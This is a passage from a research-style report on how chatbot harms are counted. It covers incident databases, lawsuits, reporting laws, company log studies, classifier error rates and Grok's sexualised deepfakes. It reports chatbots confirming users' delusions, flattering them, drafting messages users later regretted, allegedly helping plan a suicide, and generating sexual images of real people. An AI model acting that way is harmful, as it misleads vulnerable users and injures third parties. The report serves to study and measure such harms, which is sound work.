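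Several of the audits relied on the same small model from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B. It produced all the refusals in Kashif and colleagues' study, the results on the abortion survey, and some of the results on emotional requests. Larger and newer models may behave differently.

This evidence is therefore too weak to cancel out the general case for stricter guardrails, but it shows that silence after a refusal does not prove the refusal was harmless. It is most useful for finding particular guardrails that need to change. For example, a developer could stop a model from treating Xi Jinping differently from Donald Trump, or Black users differently from White ones, without loosening its rules on self-harm.

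In mental health, the people Tang and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted better refusals. They suggested that a chatbot should ask what the user means before refusing, attribute the refusal to its own limits and check on the user later. The law may lead developers to use a standard script instead. California's SB 243 requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and the researchers point out that some participants had found such generic referrals dismissive or unsafe. One professional proposed giving users a choice within the referral, by naming both the 988 line and a text-message service and asking which they would be more likely to use.

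## Incident databases, lawsuits and mandatory reports

Harm from a permissive output sometimes leaves a public record, because a death or an arrest can lead to a news story, a lawsuit or a report to a regulator, but harm from a refusal seldom does. These records include serious cases that ratings and complaints miss, though they usually depend on reports from people other than the person harmed, such as relatives and journalists.

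### Two public databases

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit news articles, academic papers, court filings and social media posts about events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Human editors then decide whether a submission describes a distinct incident and group reports of the same event. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (Mengesha et al., 2026) counts 1,460 incidents and reports that 123 named contributors sent in 84% of the 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, so the reading habits of a fairly small group help determine what the database contains.

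The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. A news service supplies clusters of articles, each covering one event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated news. At the 2026 count, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

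The OECD's total is more than six times as large, but the monitor may not have found six times as many harmful events. Its software processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so two articles published further apart may become separate incidents. A death, a lawsuit six months later and a settlement the following year could count as three incidents. The monitor also includes general articles that describe no particular event, such as one about the risks of companion chatbots.

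### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in an incident database. The table applies invented pass rates to 10,000 sudden injuries and 10,000 cases of slowly growing dependence on a chatbot. Each rate is the share of cases reaching a filter that pass it.

| Filter | What has to happen | Injuries left | Cases of dependence left |
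|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody can notice the harm | 9,000 (90% pass) | 4,000 (40% pass) |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises that AI played a part | 4,500 (50%) | 1,000 (25%) |
| Recording | A record of the harm exists and survives | 3,600 (80%) | 500 (50%) |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 1,800 (50%) | 50 (10%) |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 900 (50%) | 20 (40%) |
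| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 810 (90%) | 10 (50%) |

The database would list 81 injuries for every case of dependence, although the two harms were equally common. The gap is this large because the differences at each filter multiply. Injuries are five times as likely as cases of dependence to pass the disclosure filter, and at most 2.25 times as likely to pass any other. Even if 80% of the cases of a harm passed each filter, the database would list only 26% of them.

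A change at one stage of reporting can also look like a change in the amount of harm. If a news story led twice as many families to speak to journalists, the number of listed cases would double even though no more people had been hurt.

Harm from refusals has to pass the same six filters. This harm is especially hard to attribute, because a person who delays treatment after a chatbot declines to answer has no bad advice to point to.

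### A search for self-harm cases

Mengesha and colleagues tested the databases by trying to count the conversations in which American users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged the self-harm or failed to discourage it. They searched for cases from 2024 and 2025, partly with a language model, and then inspected the matches.

| | Matches, 2024 | Individual cases, 2024 | Matches, 2025 | Individual cases, 2025 |
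|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 2 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| OECD monitor | 8 | 1 | 77 | 3 |

The researchers found 77 matches for 2025 in the OECD monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories. The number of matches had grown almost tenfold in a year, but the number of individual cases had risen only from one to three, which is too few to establish a trend.

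The AI Incident Database had fewer duplicates, but its general stories skewed the estimated number of harms. The researchers' software estimated how many harms each entry represented, since a single entry can cover many victims. The estimated total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, largely because of two entries. One was about OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was about harmful chatbot personas on several platforms.

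Adding the six cases to the three could count some people twice, because the databases draw on much of the same news. Six is closer to a lower bound on the true total, but only if all six allegations are correct. The true total is probably far higher, since conversations that end without an injury rarely make the news, and the researchers' rough estimate from OpenAI's figures is in the millions of conversations.

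### How news attention distorts the counts

Public interest in AI can push incident counts up or down. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that more incidents get into the AI Incident Database when AI attracts more attention. But as AI becomes routine, each incident is less newsworthy. A newspaper may put the first death linked to a chatbot on its front page and ignore the fiftieth. The researchers suspect that this second effect is much stronger.

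The researchers' main comparison is between an index of AI incidents and an index of AI use. They built the incident index from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on banned accounts and harmful content. Between 2023 and 2025 it rose almost fourfold, while the index of AI use rose about nineteenfold. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%, which the researchers read as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable. But the same decline would have appeared without any improvement in safety if the share of incidents that became public had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level.

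The company figures are also biased, because a company that invests more in detection finds more violations. The figures also include harms that the company prevented. Several of the researchers work for insurers or AI companies, but they discuss these weaknesses openly and call the conclusion directional rather than definitive.

### Incidents involving children

Jiao and colleagues' study of 1,331 incidents involving children inherits many of these problems. It took 1,143 incidents from the OECD monitor, 47 from the AI Incident Database and 141 from a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository. The researchers removed duplicates but warn that related events may still appear separately.

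None of the 1,331 incidents includes a child's own account, so the record shows what adults found alarming or could take to court. Nobody writing the record had to ask the children about their experience, so it could miss, for example, that the worst part for a girl in a fake nude image might have been how her friends behaved afterwards.

The total also covers every kind of AI and includes incidents that involved only a credible risk of harm, so it can't be read as the number of children whom chatbots have hurt. In one incident, which a stricter chatbot would not have prevented, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student.

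Two members of the team coded each incident by type of harm and main cause. They attributed 779 incidents (59%) to how people and organisations used or governed the system, and 196 (15%) to the model's behaviour or a technical failure. This suggests that better refusals alone would prevent only some of the harm. The split is provisional because the coders' agreement on causes was 0.67, below the minimum of 0.8 that researchers usually want for firm conclusions. The 779 incidents also include 146 cases of overreliance or misleadingly human-like design, some of which a guardrail on companion chatbots might have prevented.

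Jiao and colleagues want companies to report such incidents, including the child's age band and whether the child had used the system. Knowing whether the child had used it would make it possible to count third-party victims separately.

### What companies tell investors

Companies sometimes learn of an incident before any journalist does. Those registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must also disclose significant risks to investors in their filings. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these filings warn of the harms that appear in incident databases.

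The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from the same three databases that Jiao and colleagues used. In 1,901 of these, an SEC-registered company had provided or deployed the system and had filed reports both before and after the incident. The researchers used language models to sort the incidents and the companies' warnings into 24 types of risk, then checked whether each company had warned of the type that led to the incident.

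| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Whether companies disclosed a risk depended heavily on who would suffer the consequences. Their filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation and damage to the news media. For example, filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned of the kind of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, but not of the kind involved when changes to Google's search algorithms that month cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%.

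The law explains much of this gap, because disclosure requirements depend on what a reasonable investor would consider important. Companies need not disclose a harm that costs them nothing. The share of incidents whose risk type the company had never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but one general sentence about AI errors can count as disclosure. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or less than 2%.

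The filings also leave out companies that were not registered with the SEC. OpenAI was not in the sample, although the researchers linked it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The comparison starts from incidents already in a database, so it cannot find harms that both the news and the companies missed.

### Lawsuits need a family, a lawyer and a chat log

Incident databases seldom include the conversation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that voluntary databases usually omit sensitive material, such as the reasoning an AI agent wrote before it acted. They want developers to keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request. For now, a lawsuit is one of the few ways private chats become public.

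A lawsuit over a death usually needs a relative who knows about the chatbot, a lawyer who thinks the claim is worth pursuing, and surviving chat records. A person who lived alone may have nobody to sue on their behalf. A family may be unable to unlock the phone or may find that the user deleted the conversations.

Florida's case against OpenAI shows how much depends on these earlier steps. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of deceptive and unfair trade practices and creating a public nuisance. Its contents are allegations, which the state makes "upon information and belief" except for the defendants' public statements. The state also chooses which messages to quote.

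The state alleges that ChatGPT helped sixteen-year-old Adam Raine plan his suicide and never refused to discuss it. Its quotations from his chats come from a lawsuit filed in August 2025. The state also alleges, quoting a complaint by a victim's widow, that ChatGPT advised a student who shot two people dead and injured six others at Florida State University in 2025. Her husband was a third-party victim, and her case depends on conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing him. For other deaths, the state relies on press reports about families' lawsuits.

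An attorney general can act for people who have no family or cannot afford a lawyer, but must first find them. In these examples, relatives and journalists had already found the people involved, so the state's complaint does not independently confirm what the families allege. It could also add to the duplicates in an automated monitor, which might list the same death when it happens, when the family sues and when the state sues.

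Living users have to recognise the harm before they can sue. According to the complaint, ChatGPT spent weeks persuading Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school, that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. A former OpenAI safety researcher cited by the state found that the chatbot flattered Brooks in 91% of its messages. Brooks sued OpenAI only after learning the discovery was not real.

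The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of harm because suing usually requires a lawyer and a recognised legal claim. A user who has gradually lost touch with friends may have neither, unlike a newspaper whose articles have turned up in training data. Trout and colleagues took 411 distinct cases from a database at George Washington University and found 173 about generative AI that began between 2023 and 2025, including copyright and defamation disputes. They caution that the number of suits reflects the legal market's response to AI as well as the underlying harm.

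### What the law requires companies to report

Laws can require companies to report incidents that no journalist or lawyer has found. The European Union's AI Act does this in two provisions, and California and New York have passed narrower laws.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | To whom | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | August 2025 |
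| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | In practice, December 2027 or later |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | State authorities, within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A few developers of the most advanced models | Similar events | State authorities, within 72 hours | January 2027 |

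Article 73 covers high-risk systems, including AI used in hiring, education and credit decisions. The EU has postponed many of the rules for these systems through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for these systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in a different chapter and may formally apply already, but it can have little effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply.

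From 2 December 2026, the same amendment bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The ban could protect people like the girls in Almendralejo, but it creates no duty to report such images, and a victim may still not know that one exists.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers". The version signed in December 2025 had a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's,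 and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that it could conflict with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law.

The two state laws would not normally cover one teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, because they address large-scale catastrophes. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes a person's death, so Article 55 could cover such a case. But the duty under Article 55 falls on the company that developed the model, not on a separate company that builds a companion app on it. Mengesha and colleagues also argue that the EU's definition leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

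None of these laws requires the authorities to publish individual reports, so researchers and the public may learn little from them, although a regulator could still investigate. The laws also rely on companies to report, and companies can report only the harm they know about.

### Under-reporting of drug side effects

Drug safety is a useful comparison because doctors have been reporting side effects for decades and researchers have measured how many go unreported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 43 estimates from 37 studies in 12 countries. In the median estimate, 94% of the side effects that researchers had detected went unreported, according to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

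Estimates of the true total vary widely across that range. If 94% of cases go unreported, 100 reports represent about 1,700 side effects. At 82% they represent about 560, and at 98%, 5,000.

Even for serious reactions to particular drugs, the median under-reporting rate across studies was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Of 674 cases over six years, only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. Reporting was much higher at one Australian centre, where 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had a report on file.

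These rates do not transfer directly to chatbots, for which the true rate could be worse. A doctor who sees a severe rash can check the known side effects of the patient's drugs, but one who sees a patient with delusions may never ask about chatbots. Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* says that Britain and many other countries require reports of harm from medicines and medical devices but have no comparable rule for chatbots. Most people do not submit reports to the incident databases because they have not heard of them. Reiter suggests extending existing product safety schemes to chatbots and making it easy for users to report problems.

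The drug researchers measured under-reporting by looking for side effects in hospitals and general practices, then checking how many had reached the reporting system. A similar check for chatbots would need patients' records or the companies' logs.

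## What company logs show about silent users

Chatbot companies' logs include conversations with users who never rate an answer, complain or sue. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend, so nobody close to her could have reported those conversations before she died.

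Logs also contain refusals that nobody complained about. In an earlier study of emotional conversations, Anthropic found that Claude resisted the user's requests in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling chats, usually for safety reasons, such as when a user asked for dangerous weight-loss advice.

### Searching chats without reading them

A company can search its logs with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. If it runs the classifier on a random sample of conversations, someone who never gives feedback is as likely to be in the sample as someone who gives it every day, as long as both use the chatbot equally often.

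Anthropic studies conversation logs with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. A researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance the user wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. The software then groups the answers, and the researcher sees only the final categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

The results depend on how researchers word their questions, and Anthropic acknowledges that mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. A question about whether the user is "in danger", for example, might count a climber asking about ropes. Anthropic's staff revise their questions over several weeks. Outside researchers who used the tool in 2026 tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations,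 which are less casual.

Companies also run classifiers during conversations. When Anthropic's suicide and self-harm classifier flags a chat, a banner directs the user to a helpline. The classifier also flags fiction about suicide. That is reasonable for a banner, since showing a novelist a helpline number does little harm, but a count of the flags would overstate how many users were at risk. Classifiers can also miss cases. OpenAI has said that harmful content sometimes got past its safeguards because a classifier underestimated its severity.

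### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

The most detailed public study of this kind is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic. The study defines a person as disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A chat seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation could push the user in one of these directions.

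1. They took a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.
2. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. This left 110,233.
3. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of potential harm. It also rated four warning signs, such as vulnerability, that could make harm more likely.
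4. Opus described the behaviour it had found. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group without quoting any user directly.

| Rated severe | Example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Potential for distorted value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
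| Potential for distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user has no sense of identity without Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependence | The user cannot get through the day without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating Claude as an authority | The user submits completely to Claude's wisdom | 1 in 3,900 |

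Even the most common of these is rare, but the researchers calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, the same rates would mean about 76,000 conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

The risk also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

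In some of the severe cases, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were stalking the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In others, it wrote romantic messages for users to send, with emojis, and advised them to wait three or four hours before sending them. Users typically asked for this kind of help and rarely pushed back. False beliefs tended to become more elaborate as a conversation went on.

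The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and to have acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 270). Many users in the second group had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case of a user whose value judgements had changed in this way, but a user might not notice such a change for years.

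### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

Sharma and colleagues also ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of potential harm, interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average.

When the harm appeared to have happened, users who had visibly adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs up than average, but users who had acted against their values, and often said they regretted it, gave fewer. Ratings were also below average where a user's value judgements seemed to have changed.

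Developers can rely on ratings as a warning when users recognise that a conversation harmed them. A man who regrets sending a breakup message may give the conversation a thumbs down, but a man who now believes that his neighbours are spying on him may give it a thumbs up, because he thinks the chatbot has uncovered the truth. Making the rating button easier to find might only add another thumbs up in his case, and training on user ratings would then reward the answer that misled him.

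However, the contrast arises partly from how the researchers identified harm. They recognised harmful actions largely by users' expressions of regret, so low ratings for those conversations are unsurprising. Someone who sent a message scripted by the chatbot, lost a friend and never blamed the chatbot would not be in that group. The result therefore doesn't show that people usually notice when a chatbot has led them to act badly. The finding on value judgements is weaker still, because the researchers could not find a genuine example to check that classifier against.

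The high ratings also don't prove that users prefer distorted answers. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. A frightened person may be grateful for any sympathetic answer.

The researchers also tested a preference model, which serves as a reward model in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers that the preference model scored highest neither substantially raised nor lowered the share that were disempowering. The scores therefore did not reflect the strong liking for such answers that users' ratings suggest, but they did not filter out such answers either. The researchers caution that the model they used to identify disempowering answers was inconsistent.

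### A rise that may come from who gives ratings

In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the new models alone cannot explain the rise, because it continued gradually over several months. A shift towards riskier topics cannot fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics.

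Another possible explanation is that the mix of people giving ratings changed. As models improve, fewer users have a reason to report basic failures. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have potential for disempowerment and 400 are complaints about failures such as broken code. If a better model halves those complaints, 800 rated conversations remain, and the same 50 make up 6.25% of the total instead of 5%. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude.

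Rated conversations differ from ordinary ones. In a test, Haiku kept about 22% of 5,000 rated conversations as potentially relevant, compared with 7% of the random sample. The random sample better represents ordinary use, but it covers only one week and so cannot show a trend. Anthropic says it keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers could not take earlier samples.

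### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI has published estimates for people as well as messages. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of users who show possible signs of three problems in a given week. The technology newsletter Platformer converted these shares into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
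|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users are in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. Taken at face value, the estimates imply a total between 1.2 million people, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and about 3 million, if they do not overlap at all.

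These are estimates of exposure, or how many people could have suffered a given harm. They do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many would have been in distress without it and some may have found it helpful.

OpenAI did not publish the rate of bad answers, so the number of users who received one cannot be calculated. It said that an update to GPT-5 had reduced the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by about 65%, both for suicide and self-harm and for psychosis and other severe symptoms. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI did publish test scores, such as 91% acceptable responses on suicide and self-harm, up from 77%, but only for deliberately difficult conversations. The standard is also open to dispute, since the clinicians who judged responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

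OpenAI warned that its estimates of distress might change materially as its methods improved, but two later updates gave no new estimates. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February. If 0.15% of them still showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be at least 1.35 million people. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, reported test results. According to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026), OpenAI had also released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT by October.

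Anthropic's figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations rather than people, and their definition of severe vulnerability covers many kinds of crisis, including bereavement and financial collapse. Anthropic's account of how Claude handles suicide and self-harm gives its models' test results but not the number of users who saw the crisis banner. Anthropic also requires users to be at least 18, so its logs should include fewer teenagers than OpenAI's.

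### Why rare problems are hard to count

A classifier can be right about almost everyone and still badly misestimate how common a rare problem is. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the problem whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the problem whom it leaves unflagged.

Suppose a company has one million users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk of suicide. A classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. The other 998,500 users are not at risk, but with 99.9% specificity the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or about 1,000 people. It flags about 2,350 users in all, so the measured rate is 0.23%, more than half as high again as the true rate. A small change in specificity makes a large difference:

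| Specificity | True cases flagged | False cases flagged | Measured rate | Share of flagged users at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 1,350 | 100 | 0.14% | 93% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | 1,000 | 0.23% | 57% |
| 99% | 1,350 | 10,000 | 1.1% | 12% |

OpenAI describes the same problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a rare disease. It has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

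A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct the estimate:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity, or 0.1% in the example. The formula then gives (0.235% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001), which is the correct 0.15%. But if the company wrongly believed that the false alarm rate was 0.2%, it would get 0.04%, and if it believed the rate was 0.05%, it would get 0.21%.

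To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, a company would have to check about 3,000 users who are not at risk and find no false alarms among them.

OpenAI did not publish error rates with its estimates or say whether it had corrected for them. If 0.15% was the raw share of users flagged by a classifier as accurate as the one in the example, the true share would be about 0.06%, or roughly 445,000 people instead of 1.2 million. If the classifier raised no false alarms but caught only half the true cases, the total would be 2.4 million. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* uses OpenAI's figures in its estimate of self-harm conversations, so any error in them affects that estimate too.

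Sharma and colleagues published small-scale checks of their classifiers. One person labelled 50 English conversations on all seven scales, producing 350 labels. Opus gave the same rating for 74% of these labels and was within one level for 96%. In a separate test, Haiku wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

A check of 50 conversations cannot rule out an error rate of 1%. If Opus had wrongly given a severe rating for distorted beliefs to 1% of the 110,233 conversations it assessed, it would have produced about 1,100 false cases, nearly as many as the roughly 1,140 cases the study found in total. The true error rate may be much lower, but the researchers warn against treating their results as precise.

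The figures for conversations in which harm appeared to have happened are uncertain in the same way. The researchers say these figures are probably a lower bound, because many users never return to describe what went wrong. That is true only if false alarms are rare. The researchers expect so, because the classifiers would otherwise have flagged many spurious cases in the rated conversations, but they had only a handful of genuine examples on which to test the classifiers.

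### What logs leave out

A log ends when the user stops typing. If a user in crisis closes the app, the company usually cannot tell whether they called a friend, went to hospital or died.

People other than the user appear in the logs only as the user describes them. In the disempowerment study, the distorted beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. Claude sometimes called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" having heard only the user's side, and the partner could not reply. The study is even less informative about deliberate abuse, because Haiku removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. A request for help stalking a former girlfriend would probably have been removed, so the results would not include her as a third-party victim.

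Looking at conversations one at a time can also miss harm that builds up slowly. A hundred severe conversations could come from a hundred people or from five people who each had twenty. OpenAI says some risks become clear only across separate conversations, for example when a harmless-looking request follows signs of distress in an earlier chat. Its models now write short "safety summaries" of such signs, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. The summaries could help ChatGPT respond to an individual user, but they are not a study of how users fare over months.

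The companies also control the data, choose the questions and definitions, and decide whether to publish the answers. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and the AI testing organisation METR, design their own studies. Each group analysed about 250,000 conversations without seeing the original text. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude, but could not block a finding for being inconvenient. In each study, it altered or removed less than 5% of the categories because they described how users got around its safeguards. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. If so, no outside group has published a similar check of OpenAI's estimates.

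Better checks would reduce users' privacy. To measure a classifier's errors directly, someone has to read conversations, including many from people who are not at risk. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a small team at OpenAI already reads disturbing chats and cannot keep up. One person who did this work felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living. Automated analysis is less intrusive, but some users may object to that too, especially if they confided in a chatbot because they thought nobody would find out. If they stop sharing their worst thoughts, those thoughts will be missing from the logs too.

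## Surveys, health records and victims who never used the system

Company logs show people other than the user only as the user describes them. If a user has a chatbot turn a woman's photograph into a sexual image, she takes no part in the conversation and may not know the image exists. Researchers can learn about her only by finding the image or asking her. They can also use surveys and medical records to find users who were harmed but never complained.

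### Grok's images of people on X

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording that AI has made or altered. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, for sexual deepfakes of real people. A user could reply to someone else's photo, tag Grok's public account and ask it to show the person in a bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok would post the result publicly. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok usually refused to make nude images but agreed to show people in revealing clothes, so its guardrail stopped only some of the abuse.

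Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. Some of the women in the sexual images were celebrities, but others appeared to be ordinary X users.

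*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, examined 20,000 of Grok's images and found that only 6% showed a recognisable public figure. The study also collected 50,000 posts that tagged Grok. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies, the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. The 97.5% covers every kind of request, including factual questions, so it is not the share of images made without consent, but it does show that people routinely used Grok on other people's posts.

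The users who asked for these images mostly got what they wanted. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. A developer that judged Grok only by how much people used it would have considered it a success.

### Estimating the number of images

Three outside groups estimated how many of Grok's public images were sexual.

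| Group | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 chosen at random, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

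All three used AI models to sort the images. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand, and the New York Times journalists checked a selection.

To estimate a total, the researchers multiplied the share of sexualised images in their samples by the number of images Grok had posted. The New York Times estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, counted 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, 101 of which probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling these counts up to about 4.6 million images gives roughly 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children.

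The figure for children is less certain because it depends on only 101 images. Chance alone could plausibly have put the estimate anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging age could matter as much. If the software wrongly labelled one image in a thousand as a sexualised image of a child, that would account for 20 of the 101. Bouchaud used a different method and found 30 images of girls or very young women in minimal clothing in a sample that was also 20,000 images. That sample ended on 1 January, when the surge was just beginning, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

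Later accounts have made these estimates sound more precise than they are. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) calls all 3 million images non-consensual. But the Center classified images by what they showed, such as underwear, swimwear or a sexual pose, which does not establish whether the person had consented. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, for example, could have counted. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is a central estimate, not a lower bound. The Center's definition of a sexualised image also may not match the legal definition of abuse material.

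The totals also don't show how many people Grok's users targeted, since one photo can lead to many images. Bouchaud describes users answering a single post by a young person with a series of degrading and sexual requests. Conger and colleagues mention an older deepfake forum that held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, about 11 per person, but nobody has published a similar ratio for Grok.

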